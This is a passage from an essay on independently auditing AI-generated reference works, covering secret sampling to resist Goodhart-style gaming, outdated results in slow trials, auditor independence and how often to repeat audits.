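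Publishing a test invites people to game it, as Goodhart's law would predict. The auditor should publish the method but keep the sampled entries secret and draw new ones each time. A publisher that doesn't know which entries will be sampled can improve its score only by improving the whole work or by finding a loophole. It might cut every statement it was unsure about, which would lower the error rate but leave readers with less information. Counting omissions should reveal this. Keeping measurement separate from rewards also helps. Patterson notes that the ONS reported on productivity after the fact and set no targets, while the Treasury and government departments set their own.

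The hardest objection to answer is that results go out of date. The Swedish researchers enrolled their first participants in April 2021 and published the main outcome in January 2026, when much better AI was available. Any test with a delayed outcome has this problem, since one that waits two years for cancers to appear can only give results for software at least two years old. Developers can reasonably argue that an old version's failure is weak evidence about a new version, but so is an old version's pass, because updates can bring new errors. The practical answer is to combine a slow, thorough test with quick checks on each new version, and to repeat the slow test if the quick checks give different results.

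### Who should run the audit, and when to repeat it

Neither publisher should run the audit, because both would gain from a particular result. A university, a public statistics office or a group of libraries that might buy the work would be a better choice, provided its payment doesn't depend on the verdict. The Swedish trial is a good model. The Swedish Cancer Society, the Confederation of Regional Cancer Centres and the Swedish government paid for it, and the researchers registered it publicly and defined the main outcome in the protocol. An auditor can similarly deposit the sampling plan, severity classes and minimum standards with a third party before checking begins, and commit to publishing the results even if they embarrass whoever paid.

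The auditor will need the publisher's cooperation for some of the work, particularly to get the full list of entries and the server logs. Both publishers should be able to challenge individual findings before publication, and the auditor should record the disputes and their outcomes. Nature's quarrel with Britannica might have been shorter if Britannica had seen the reviewers' texts first. If a publisher refuses access, the auditor can still run the tests that don't require it, and the report should state which measures are missing.

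Each verdict should include its date, the model version and the tools the human staff were using. Repeating the audit every year is probably enough for a stable reference work. The auditor should repeat it sooner if a new model rewrites a large share of the entries, if the publisher changes how it reviews them or if someone finds an error that recurs across many entries. Maintenance needs more frequent checks, because Grokipedia's updates stopped for five months and a yearly audit could have missed the whole halt. An auditor could measure every month how quickly entries change after elections, mergers and drug withdrawals, since this takes little work.
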